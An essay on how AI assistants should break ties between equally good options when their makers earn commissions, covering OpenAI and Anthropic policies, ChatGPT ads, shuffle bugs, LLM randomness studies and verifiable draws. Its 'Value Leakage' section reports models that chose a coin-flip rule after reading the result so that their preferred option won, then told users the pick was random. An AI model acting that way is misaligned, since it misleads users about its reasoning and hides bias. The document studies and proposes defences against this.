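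The Model Spec illustrates the rule with a user on ChatGPT's free plan who is curious about upgrading. The user mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and is short of money. A good answer compares the plans and adds that the free one may well be enough, rather than telling the user to "definitely upgrade". A model may recommend a paid plan when it is the best fit, but because of the potential conflict of interest, it should avoid steering users towards paid options unless this "clearly aligns with the user's explicit goals and circumstances".

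The word "clearly" matters for ties because it puts the burden of proof on recommending the option that earns OpenAI money. If the paid plan is only as good as the free one, the model shouldn't push it. By the same reasoning, if an assistant's maker earns $6 from one of two flights to Chicago that suit a traveller equally well, the assistant shouldn't steer the traveller to that flight.

This is the closest the Model Spec comes to a rule for ties, but it doesn't fit the flights exactly, because someone who upgrades for no reason pays more, while the traveller pays $180 either way. The advice also doesn't settle which flight to name. If a model had to name one and always avoided the one that paid its maker, it would favour the other airline.

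### When the instruction comes from a shop

In another of OpenAI's examples, the model works for a shop called Acme. The operator has told it not to bring up other shops and, if a customer asks about them, to steer the conversation back to Acme's products without disparaging the other shops. A customer asks whether the model can sell them a competitor's product. In the approved reply, the model declines and offers to describe Acme's similar products.

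The two examples are consistent, because the root rule bars only goals that the model adds for itself. The operator gave it the goal of selling Acme's products, and the customer knows that the shop is Acme's. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition is a weak safeguard in a tie, since a customer who loses almost nothing has no reason to leave.

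So if the $6 goes to a travel agency, and the agency has told the model to prefer the airline that pays, the root rule doesn't stop the model from complying. The agency may not even need to give that instruction, because the Model Spec tells the model to consider the plausible unstated goals of operators, users, third parties and OpenAI when it interprets instructions, and a model on a booking site could easily infer that the site wants to sell its partners' flights. However, the same passage forbids the model to pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor logically imply, so one could argue that it should ignore the partners until the operator mentions them.

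OpenAI's honesty rules may not help the traveller much either. By default, the model shouldn't withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also shouldn't covertly pursue goals that materially influence its answers without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level". That level can be the operator's, so the agency's own consent might be enough. An operator can also explicitly override the default, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of deception.

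Whether a commission is material in a tie is also debatable, much as it was in the Commonwealth case. The agency could argue that a traveller who is indifferent between the flights wouldn't care about the commission. But the traveller might care a good deal when deciding whether to trust the assistant with the next trip.

OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a higher standard. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's commitments never to intentionally compromise objectivity through the hidden instructions in its own products, and to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI encourages operators to follow its principles for ChatGPT but doesn't require them to.

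### Anthropic's constitution

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take account of legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. Beyond that, Anthropic says its interests should get no special weight in how Claude informs, advises or helps people. It also doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake.

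Suppose Anthropic ran the travel assistant and would receive the $6. It would be a stretch to call a lost commission financial harm, so the exception probably doesn't apply. "No special weight" may still allow ordinary weight, but counting everyone's dollars equally wouldn't break the tie if the two airlines otherwise earn the same from a ticket, because the airline loses the $6 that Anthropic gains. A model would prefer the first flight only if it gave more weight to Anthropic's $6 than to the airline's, which the constitution rules out.

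Operators get more room, since they can restrict and adjust what Claude does, and Claude should generally follow their unexplained instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. But they can't turn Claude against its users. An instruction to promote the sponsored flight to Mumbai, which cost at least $501 more, is hard to reconcile with that limit. An instruction to prefer the paying airline for flights between Boston and Chicago looks like ordinary business, because the traveller loses nothing at current prices. The constitution doesn't specify how large the traveller's loss must be to make such an instruction unacceptable, so in practice the operator or the model has to choose the indifference band.

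### Ads next to the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries.

OpenAI has repeatedly promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement that it was testing ads, says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". Each ad is labeled and appears separately from the answer. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes a broader promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

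The software follows the same division. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply and another chooses the ad, which also keeps a slow ad server from delaying an answer. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations and looks for ads that match them. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests candidate ads.

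In February, OpenAI said that when it had several advertisers to choose from, it would first show the one most relevant to the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the system now runs auctions. Auctions normally take bids into account, so if two airlines' ads are equally relevant, the higher bidder probably gets the space.

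Suppose ChatGPT tells the traveller that the two flights are equally good, and an ad for the first airline appears below. The traveller has no reason to prefer the second flight, so the ad may well break the tie. An ad is much better than a hidden commission, because the traveller can see who paid for it and can ignore it. But OpenAI can keep its promise about answers and still make money from ties.

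In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is useful evidence on whether people find the ads annoying, but weaker evidence that the answers are independent, because users can hardly notice how an assistant breaks ties.

Ads also bring in little money per user so far. EconoTimes reports that in August they were earning OpenAI $1 billion a year, and OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. That is about 83 cents per user a year, though many of those users see no ads. At that rate, a single $6 commission on a flight would bring in about as much as showing one user ads for seven years. A company that keeps its answers free of advertising could therefore still be strongly tempted by a share of purchases.

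OpenAI has also moved some selling into separate conversations, much as *ChatGPT Can't Sell* recommends. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. This protects users only if they remember whether they are talking to ChatGPT or to a seller's agent.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. It promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers wouldn't influence Claude's answers, and that answers wouldn't include product placements users hadn't asked for. It left open changing this policy and said it would explain why if it did. Anthropic also said it was interested in having Claude make purchases and bookings for users. An assistant without ads could still earn commissions on those transactions, so for a purchasing agent the constitution's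 rule on Anthropic's interests matters more than the promise about ads.

### Two shops selling the same product

ChatGPT's shopping results show how a company can restrain its model and still build its own interest into the product. OpenAI added the root rule against pursuing revenue in September 2025. Later that month it launched Instant Checkout, which earns it a fee, and made the feature's availability a factor in how ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product.

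As OpenAI points out, the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, so this didn't formally break the rule. But for someone buying shoes, the software that ranks the shops matters at least as much as the model that describes the shoes. The ranking factor also fits poorly with Altman's promise in January, because merchants that agreed to pay a fee on sales could get a higher place, even though they didn't pay for the place itself.

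That conflict has since disappeared, because OpenAI's own checkout can no longer count in a merchant's favour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that OpenAI has ended the checkout initiative and is concentrating on helping users discover businesses and products.

Shops may still differ in how easily ChatGPT finds them. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT has been taking more of its product picks from integrated feeds, which are files of product data that merchants supply. If two shops offer the same shoe at the same price and only one supplies a feed, ChatGPT may recommend that shop without comparing the two. Using feeds makes sense because their prices and stock levels are likely to be more up to date than a web page's. But a preference for feeds is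 also a tie-break rule, even if OpenAI earns nothing from it.

### Does a ban on pursuing revenue cover ties?

Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equivalent airlines nine times in ten, and its maker collects a commission on those bookings. The maker earns the same amount whatever the cause, but the cause determines whether the model has broken OpenAI's root rule against pursuing revenue. If the model picks that airline because of the commission, it breaks the rule. If it favours whichever option is listed first, and that airline's data always arrives first, it isn't pursuing revenue and complies with the rule. The same is probably true if the preference is left over from training.

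Revenue can also shape the assistant without being a goal of the model. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant, finds that users are equally satisfied with both, and releases the one that earns more in commissions. Nobody has told the model to make money, and it doesn't try to. But the company has broken a tie between two models in its own favour, and the released version will break many smaller ties the same way. OpenAI's commitment to optimise for users and not for revenue arguably forbids this, but a company bound by it could reply that it considered revenue only after the versions had proved equally helpful.

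The exact wording of a promise therefore matters. A recommendation is optimised for helpfulness if no other recommendation would be more helpful, and in an exact tie both flights meet that standard. A company could give every tie to its sponsors and still truthfully promise that its answers are optimised for what is most helpful.

The promise that ads do not influence answers is stronger, because it means the assistant must recommend what it would have recommended without the payment. Qiu and Mei use the same comparison to define commercial influence. The promise forbids letting a payment break a tie, even when no traveller is worse off, but it doesn't necessarily cover commissions. Altman's version would, because it applies to money in general.

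Even that version only removes one possible reason for picking a flight and doesn't supply another. Neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's gives the model a general rule for choosing between options that would serve the user equally well.

The Model Spec contains some hints. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insists that the model take a side in a debate, the model flips "an imaginary coin". That example is about opinions, and an imaginary coin is a poor source of chance because the result depends on the model's own tendencies. Elsewhere, OpenAI advises the model not to waste the user's time on trivial questions and to state an assumption that the user can correct. Under this advice, the model would pick one of the flights and mention what it assumed, but the advice doesn't determine which flight to pick.

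For agents that act on their own, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on the limits of the task beforehand. In its example of a business trip to London, the model confirms the dates, the hotel's location, a preference for nonstop flights and a budget of $4,000 before it books anything. These limits don't cover how to choose between equal flights or whether anyone earns a commission. An agent could break every tie in favor of the company's partners, at $5 extra each time, and stay well within the budget. The suggested format for recording the limits includes a space for additional details, where a user or company could add a tie-break rule.

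OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has published tests to track how closely they do. The tests are meant to cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples of each. They should catch a model that urges a user with little money to upgrade. They are less likely to catch a model that leans toward one of two equal options, because either recommendation is a good answer by itself and the lean shows up only over many runs, as in Pinkowish's experiment.

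## Breaking ties by the user's criteria and then by chance

A company that doesn't want to break ties in favor of the option that earns it more has to choose another rule. Every rule has some drawback for the user, and sellers can exploit all of them to some degree.

### Price, refunds and what the user already has

The simplest rule gives the tie to the option with the lower total price, including the bag, the seat and any card fee. This removes the reward for raising prices within the band. The rule can fail when the options differ in something the assistant doesn't measure. Suppose an airline removes legroom worth $4 to the traveller and cuts its fare by $1. If the assistant has no data on legroom, the airline now wins every tie and the traveller is $3 worse off. Sellers can also move part of the price into fees that appear only on the payment page.

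An assistant could instead prefer the option that is easier to undo, which helps if the options weren't really tied. If there is a 5 percent chance that the traveller will cancel, and one airline would refund $60 more than the other, the better refund is worth $3 on average, so the flights still count as tied within a $5 band. A full $180 refund against none would be worth $9, and the flights would not be tied. The user may pay slightly more for a right they never use. A seller can also exploit the rule by offering a generous refund that takes an hour on the phone to claim, since the assistant reads only the terms.

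Keeping what the user already has saves the effort of switching, but it protects a seller that raises its price a little each year, like the insurer that went from $500 to $610. The same problem could arise in KiwiSaver, New Zealand's national workplace savings scheme, which puts people who don't choose a fund into one of several approved default funds. The New Zealand Treasury's *Settings for KiwiSaver Default Funds Information Release* (2020) warns that providers might offer higher fees when they bid to stay on the approved list, because they would keep their existing members either way, though officials weren't sure how strong this effect was. When new terms began in 2021, the government automatically moved default members whose provider had lost its place, unless they objected, according to the Retirement Commission's *KiwiSaver default providers 2021-2028*. An assistant can limit the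 danger by keeping the current product only when nothing else on sale is even slightly cheaper.

### Asking the user or showing both

Asking costs the user time. When two options are tied and the assistant picks blindly, the user loses ε/4 on average compared with the better one. Let p be the chance that the user can tell which is better, and t the value of the time the question takes. Asking gains pε/4 and costs t, so it is worthwhile only if

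ε > 4t/p.

If the question takes two minutes of a traveller's time, valued at $30 an hour, t is $1. If the traveller can tell the flights apart one time in three, the threshold is $12, so an assistant with a $5 band shouldn't ask. An operator can also exploit questions by wording them to favour its partner or by asking so many that the user accepts whatever comes first.

A user can read both options in a few seconds, but one of them still has to come first, and order influences even professional readers. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. It used to list them by paper number, which depended on how quickly staff had processed each paper and had little to do with quality. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the first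 paper listed got 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations. The last paper also got extra views and downloads, probably because many readers skim the list.

The order of papers in the NBER's weekly announcement was already close to random, but all readers got the same order, so the papers near the top still had an advantage each week. In September 2015 the NBER began to randomise the order separately for each subscriber, which averages out the advantage across readers. An assistant likewise needs to make a new random draw for each user.

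### Deciding for the provider or against it

A provider could favour its own option and say so, but that wouldn't stop it from charging $5 more and keeping every tie.

An assistant could also do the opposite and give every tie to the option that earns its provider nothing. This rule has some appeal because it gives the provider a reason to reduce the number of ties, by narrowing the range of differences that count as a tie and by finding out which airline is more punctual. The rule also needs no random numbers, and a tester can catch a violation from a single recommendation, whereas detecting bias in a random choice takes many.

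But on its own, this rule protects the rival just as the other rule protected the provider. The airline that pays no commission can charge $5 more than the one that does, and the traveller loses as much as before. The provider can also disguise its interest by replacing the $6 commission with a yearly marketing fee and then claiming to earn nothing from any particular ticket. And airlines that want to win ties will stop paying commissions, which removes the conflict of interest but perhaps also the money that keeps the assistant free to use.

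The danger to prices mostly disappears if the assistant compares prices first. Only options at the same price then reach the last step, so a seller that charges a cent more loses however that step works. A provider could fairly ask why it shouldn't settle the remaining ties by commission. The reason is that airlines can match each other's fares to the cent, and the commission would then decide every sale. Airlines would bid against each other for those sales, which can push up commissions as it does for hotels on booking sites. A random draw prevents this bidding because offering a larger commission doesn't improve an airline's chances.

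### An ordered procedure

The defensible rules work better in sequence than alone. One possible order is:

1. Set ε before the search, from what the user has said or from a published default, and keep every option within ε of the best one.
2. If ε is greater than 4t/p, show the tied options in random order and ask the user to choose.
3. If the assistant didn't ask, or the user has no preference, take the lowest total price.
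4. If the prices are equal, take the option that is easier to undo.
5. If the terms are also equal, keep what the user already has.
6. If a tie remains, draw at random, with one entry for each company.

Commissions don't count for or against an option in any step. The last step, a random draw, gives each company one entry because airlines often sell the same flight under several partners' flight numbers. Otherwise, an airline that listed its flight three times against a rival's one listing would win three draws in four.

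A single weighted score would use small differences more efficiently than this sequence, in which a saving of one cent outranks a refund right worth $3. But a provider can adjust weights to suit itself. And because every option in the sequence is within ε of the best by the assistant's own estimates, the sequence can never leave the user more than ε worse off by those estimates.

In the example of the two $180 flights from Boston to Chicago, the first airline pays the provider $6 and the second pays nothing. With ε at $5, both flights are in the band, and asking the traveller a question isn't worth their time. If the cancellation terms also match and the traveller has no ticket or pass with either airline, the assistant picks a flight at random. The provider then earns an average of $3 a booking instead of $6, which means giving up $600 million a year over 200 million such purchases. That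 is a lot of money when travellers gain nothing at today's fares. The case for choosing at random depends on what airlines would charge, and how far users could trust the advice, if commissions decided ties instead. If the second airline charged $183, the assistant would book the first because it is cheaper, and the provider would keep its $6.

Suppose the same traveller wants four seats from Boston to Tokyo and has told the assistant to ignore differences of less than $100. The first airline charges $5,990 for all four and $800 to change the dates, and it pays the provider about $200. The second charges $6,040, allows free changes and pays the provider nothing. The assistant guesses that there is a 10 percent chance of a change, which makes the free changes worth $80 and the second offer $30 better overall. The $30 difference is well within the traveller's $100 band, but the band is far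 above the $12 threshold, so the assistant shows both offers and asks. The traveller knows that a relative may need an operation that month, and chooses the second airline because it allows free changes. A traveller with no preference would have got the cheaper tickets, at an estimated loss of $30.

### Why a draw can be fair

When prices are fixed, a coin toss is no cheaper for the user than any other blind rule, so its results can't explain why it seems fairer. Economists faced the same puzzle in the 1960s, because standard utility theory gives a lottery between two equally good outcomes the same value as either outcome. Peter Diamond objected that people think it fairer to draw lots between two equal candidates than to pick one.

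The philosopher John Broome explains this with the idea of a *claim*, which is a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. On Piller's account of the theory in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to the only dose of a drug, it would be perfectly fair to give it to neither. But that would waste the drug, and the benefit of treating one patient outweighs the unfairness to the other, so one of them should get it. A lottery is the second-best form of fairness because, although only one patient gets the drug, both have the same chance of it. People sometimes prefer perfect fairness. Piller mentions two competing firms that would each rather see a public resource go to neither of them than risk losing it to the other.

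Airlines probably don't have claims in this sense, because an assistant that works for the traveller doesn't owe either airline a sale. Broome's argument applies directly to a marketplace that charges sellers for a listing and promises them equal treatment, because the marketplace owes them that treatment.

A reason that fits assistants better comes from Saunders (2008), who argues in *The equality of lotteries* that when claims are equal, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. Saunders was writing after the English city of Brighton and Hove caused an outcry by using a lottery to allocate school places. Giving ties to the airline that pays the largest commission is a kind of auction. Saunders adds that a deliberate lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias. The order in which flight data arrives is a natural lottery of that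 sort.

When claims differ in strength, Broome favours a weighted lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) describes this as a lottery in which each claimant's chance matches the strength of their claim. An assistant that worked this way would sometimes recommend a plainly worse flight. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. An indifference band avoids both problems by giving every option inside the band an equal chance and options outside it none. However, the cutoff is arbitrary, since a flight that is $4.99 worse than the best can still be chosen but one that is $5.01 worse cannot.

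### The small differences a coin ignores

A stronger objection to chance is that options in a band are rarely identical, and a coin toss ignores what the assistant knows about their differences. Take the two airlines with on-time records of 81 and 82 percent, and suppose each figure covers 300 flights. If those figures are the only evidence, there is about a 62 percent chance that the second airline is really more punctual. A delay costs the traveller perhaps $30, so a one-point difference is worth 30 cents, and tossing a coin instead of choosing the second airline loses 15 cents on average.

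A fifteen-cent loss is real, so an honest advisor with fixed measures should follow them. But a provider could choose its evidence after seeing the results. If two airlines are equally good and the provider has ten independent noisy measures of them, the airline that pays the commission will lead on at least one with a probability of 99.9 percent (1 − 1/2¹⁰), and the provider can cite that measure. A company that wants to use weak evidence should therefore publish its measures and their order in advance, and draw at random only between options that are still tied after applying them.

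### Assigning people to pension funds and drug plans

In KiwiSaver, an employee's own choice of scheme takes priority over the employer's, according to Inland Revenue's *Subpart 2*. If neither has chosen one, Inland Revenue, the tax department, allocates the employee to a default fund "on a sequential basis", which is close to chance. The employee has three months after the first contribution arrives to choose another.

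This rotation gives providers nearly equal numbers of new members without using random numbers, but anyone who knows the sequence can predict which provider comes next. That is harmless for pensions, because a provider can't change its fee for one new member. But an airline that knew it would be recommended next could raise the fare for that customer.

The government also chooses which funds may take part. Investment News NZ reports that the six winning bidders in the latest round charged between 0.2 and 0.4 percent a year. New Zealand's financial regulator, the FMA, counted 305,089 default members with nearly NZ$2.8 billion in the 2021 changeover, or about NZ$9,200 each. On that balance, the most expensive fund costs about NZ$18 a year more than the cheapest, which many people would ignore. On NZ$100,000 the difference is NZ$200 a year, but the rotation still assigns members without regard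 to it. Chile's auction would send every new member to the 0.2 percent fund.

The American government did much worse by using chance too early. Medicare Part D subsidises prescription drugs through private plans, and according to Pitt Public Health, the government had randomly assigned low-income members to plans in their region since 2006. Plans cover different drugs at different prices, so two that look equal can be very different for someone who takes a particular medicine. The health economist Yuting Zhang found that most of these low-income members were not in the cheapest plan that met their needs.

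Zhang and colleagues used records for 2008 and 2009 to simulate an "intelligent reassignment" that placed each person in the cheapest plan for the drugs they had taken. The government would have saved an average of $710 per person, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and a total of $5 billion in 2009. Fierce Healthcare's *Changing Medicare Part D could save $5B* reports that patients would also have met fewer obstacles, with the share of prescriptions needing a review falling from 29 to 20 percent and the share with quantity limits from 27 to 19 percent.

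Random assignment steers nobody to a particular plan and gives the qualifying plans equal shares, according to *The Role of Beneficiary-Centered Assignment for Medicare Part D* (2007). KFF Health News' *Medicare Could Save Billions By Scrapping Random Drug Plan Assignment* adds that it keeps any one plan from getting too many very sick people, and that matching patients to plans would require a change in the law. These are reasons to be fair to the plans, but the plans were never tied for the patients, and the government already had the data to know that.

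### Microsoft's faulty shuffle

A company that tries to randomise can still do it incorrectly. In December 2009, Microsoft agreed to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers to settle a European competition case. It had first proposed listing them alphabetically by maker, but rivals complained that this would put Apple's little-used Safari first. Under the final agreement, quoted by IT World Canada, Microsoft would display the top five browsers "in random order each time".

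The screen reached European computers early in 2010, and a Slovak technology site soon reported that the order wasn't random. *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle* (Weir, 2010), extracted on Linux Today, found that Microsoft's own Internet Explorer came last half the time instead of a fifth, and that Google's Chrome appeared among the first three more often than it should have. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot* blamed poorly written code and saw nothing "nefarious" in it. Some people suspected that Microsoft knew the last place was valuable, which isn't absurd, given the extra attention that the last paper on the NBER's list received. Microsoft corrected the error within days of Weir's post.

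The programmer had tried to shuffle the browsers with a sorting routine. Such a routine repeatedly compares two items to decide which comes first, and a common shortcut is to make each decision at random. *How not to shuffle a list* calls this "very, very wrong". Suppose the routine takes the items one by one and moves each to the left until a random decision stops it. The last of five items has a fifty-fifty chance of not moving at all, so it ends up last half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Other routines produce other patterns, but none that makes a limited number of fifty-fifty decisions can give every order of the five browsers the same chance. If a routine makes at most m decisions, the probability of each order is a whole number divided by 2ᵐ. Five browsers have 120 possible orders, and no such fraction equals 1/120.

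The correct method, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, is hardly longer. For n items in places 1 to n:

1. Start with i = 1.
2. Draw a whole number j from i to n, each equally likely.
3. Swap the items in places i and j. If j equals i, leave the item where it is.
4. Add 1 to i, and repeat from step 2 until i reaches n.

With five browsers, the draws have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 equally likely outcomes, and each produces a different order. Drawing j from all five places every time would make some orders more likely than others, because the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible outcomes don't divide evenly among 120 orders. An assistant needs only the first draw to recommend one of several tied flights.

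### Language models asked to pick at random

Models do badly when a company skips the programming and tells them to choose at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of replies. Told not to pick 42, it picked 37 more than half the time. When it flipped an imaginary coin, 85 percent of the flips were heads, so if heads meant the first airline, that airline would win 85 percent of ties.

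When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the model answered A every time, although it could describe the correct proportions when Jang and colleagues asked for them. Rewording the request didn't solve the problem. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more varied, wouldn't solve it either. Some tasks would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce the correct proportions, and the maximum is 2.

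Post-training appears to make this worse. Jang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 from each stage of its training and measured how far each version's answers were from the proportions they had asked for, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.24 before post-training and grew at every stage, to 0.44 at the end. This may be because post-training rewards a model for giving the best answer, even though there isn't one when options are tied.

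In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 sets of equivalent options, 50 times each, and told them to choose at random without reasoning first. In some cases a model picked one option 97 percent of the time, when an even spread would have been 25 percent. How evenly a model chose also varied with the language of the request. On a scale from 0 (the same answer every time) to 1 (perfectly even), Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 on the text questions in English and 0.18 in Chinese, so English and Chinese speakers could get quite different treatment from the same assistant.

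Newer models that reason before answering are no better at choosing randomly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six of them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were equal, GPT-6 Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84 percent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 51 percent of the time overall, but 35 percent when it came first and 67 percent when it came second. In a separate game where neither move was better, each of the three commercial models chose the first move listed in at least 348 of 360 replies.

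Showing the models their earlier choices produced a different fault, as most of them alternated when told to mix equally. Google's Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences of ten, whereas the split would have varied with real coin tosses. Alternating would give two airlines equal shares, but either airline could easily predict when it would be chosen next.

An outside random number generator solved most of the problem. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' choices and nine stated probabilities. Even perfectly random choices would have missed by about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, because Foster ran fewer tests on the first three.

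| Model | Without a generator | With a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models are much more reliable at converting a random number into a choice than at choosing randomly themselves. But a model may not use the random number generator it is offered. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions when the two moves were equally attractive, but in only 7 percent when one carried a larger prize. Foster didn't test commissions, but a model informed of one might also not use the generator.

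### When the model writes the rule after the draw

A model can also misuse a generator. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, friends in Los Angeles ask a model to choose at random between two weekend plans. The researchers had separately asked each model to rate 100 activities, and they compared the ratings with how often the model chose each activity. For GPT-5.5 without tools, the correlation was 0.82, so its "random" picks were mostly the activities it had rated highly. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

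The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second. Whether the last digit was even or odd could serve as a coin flip, and GPT-5.5 checked the clock every time, but the correlation fell only to 0.53. It often read the time first and then decided which option an even or odd digit would select. Claude Opus 4.7, at a lower reasoning setting, did the same when it had to choose between climbing Mount Baldy and bottle service at a nightclub. It had rated the climb much higher, and when the digits didn't favor the climb under one rule, it used a different rule under which the climb won. A tool that returned heads or tails reduced GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14, probably because heads naturally means the first option.

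The models mostly told the friends that the choice was random, but such statements are generally poor evidence of randomness. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that, in tests of social bias, answers that two models had described as random favoured a particular target 65 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the test.

### A draw that the user can check

The software around the model should therefore make the draw, and the model should only report it. The software needs a generator whose output nobody can predict. Princeton CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) describes voting machines that labelled each ballot record with a number that looked random but came from a fixed procedure. An outsider could reverse the procedure to recover the order in which people had voted. If an airline could predict an assistant's draws in this way, it could raise its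 fare just before a draw it was going to win.

The draw must also be fixed, but still unknown to the provider, when the provider labels the flights. If the provider already knows that the next number is even, it can give the even label to the airline that pays. If it labels the flights first and then draws in private, it can draw again when it dislikes the result. With one redraw allowed per tie, it would get the result it wanted in three ties out of four.

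Cryptographers have a standard way to do this, using a *hash function*, which turns any number into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to calculate, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to the number or find another number that fits. For the two flights to Chicago, the draw could go as follows:

1. The provider's server and the traveller's device each choose a long random number, and exchange only the fingerprints. Neither can now change its number or knows the other's.
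2. The server labels the tied flights 0 and 1 in order of flight number, and sends the list to the device.
3. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the fingerprints.
4. The software combines the two numbers, calculates the fingerprint of the result, and divides it by two. The remainder, 0 or 1, picks the flight.

Anyone who keeps the numbers and the list can repeat the calculation later. As long as either side chose its number honestly, the other can't steer the result. The side that reveals its number last could still see that it has lost and pretend that the connection failed, so the record should list every draw in numbered order, including abandoned ones.

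This protects the traveller only if the provider can't choose both numbers. Often the provider also makes the app on the traveller's phone, so it could choose both. In that case it could use a public beacon, a service run by somebody else that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The server would record the labelled flights by ten o'clock, say, and use the first number the beacon published after that. Waiting a minute or so wouldn't matter for a flight next month, but it might for the last seat on a flight tonight.

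The record proves that the draw was fair, but not that it included the right flights. If the provider's search left out a third flight at $176, a fair draw between the two at $180 still leaves the traveller $4 worse off.

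## What disclosure does and what an advisor should say

Few travellers will check the record of a random draw, so most will know only what the assistant tells them when it recommends a flight.

### Four things an assistant can disclose

An assistant choosing between the two $180 flights from Boston to Chicago could tell the traveller that the flights are tied, how it broke the tie, that its provider earns money from one of them, and how much. Companies often give only a vague notice about commissions, but each of these facts has a different use.

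If the assistant says that two flights are tied and names the other one, the traveller can use knowledge that the assistant lacks. For example, they may have points with the second airline or dislike its seats. If the band is $5 and one traveller in three can tell which flight suits them better, naming the other flight is worth about 42 cents on average (pε/4, as for a question). Reading the extra sentence takes perhaps five seconds, which costs about 4 cents at $30 an hour. So an assistant should usually mention a tie, even when it isn't worth asking the traveller to settle it.

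A traveller who knows the tie-break rule can object to it. If the assistant broke the tie by price, they can say they would rather have the better refund. If it chose at random, they know the flight has no hidden advantage and they can switch without losing anything. They can't verify from one booking how the assistant broke the tie, so they have much more reason to trust its explanation if a record of past bookings supports it.

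Knowing which flight the provider gains from helps the traveller decide whether to believe that the flights are tied, and how carefully to check the next recommendation. If the flights are exactly tied, it gives the traveller no reason to switch, because both are equally good for them.

The size of the commission indicates how strong the advisor's temptation is. A $60 commission gives the traveller more reason than a $6 one to look at another site. But the commission is easy to mistake for an extra charge to the traveller, even when both tickets have the same price.

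### Advisors who exaggerate more after disclosing

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the classic experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes the setup. "Estimators" guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned money for accuracy. "Advisors" had better information and suggested values, but some of them earned money only if the estimators guessed too high. When these advisors had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less than they would have without disclosure, and the advisors earned more.

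In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) got a similar result with 97 pairs of people. In each pair, the advisor saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 of them were filled. The other person saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate of the number filled that was within ten of the truth. The advisor earned $5 if the estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100.

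| Average result | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, above the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Estimate, above the true number | 14 | 100 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |
| Advisor's earnings | $3.53 | $6.09 |

The fall in the estimators' earnings was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). Estimators who saw the disclosure trusted their advisors less, yet on average their estimates were further from the truth than the advice.

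*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people judged misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came before it, an effect known as moral licensing. Some advisors also exaggerated their advice to offset how much they expected people to discount it, while a smaller group toned theirs down so it wouldn't look obviously biased.

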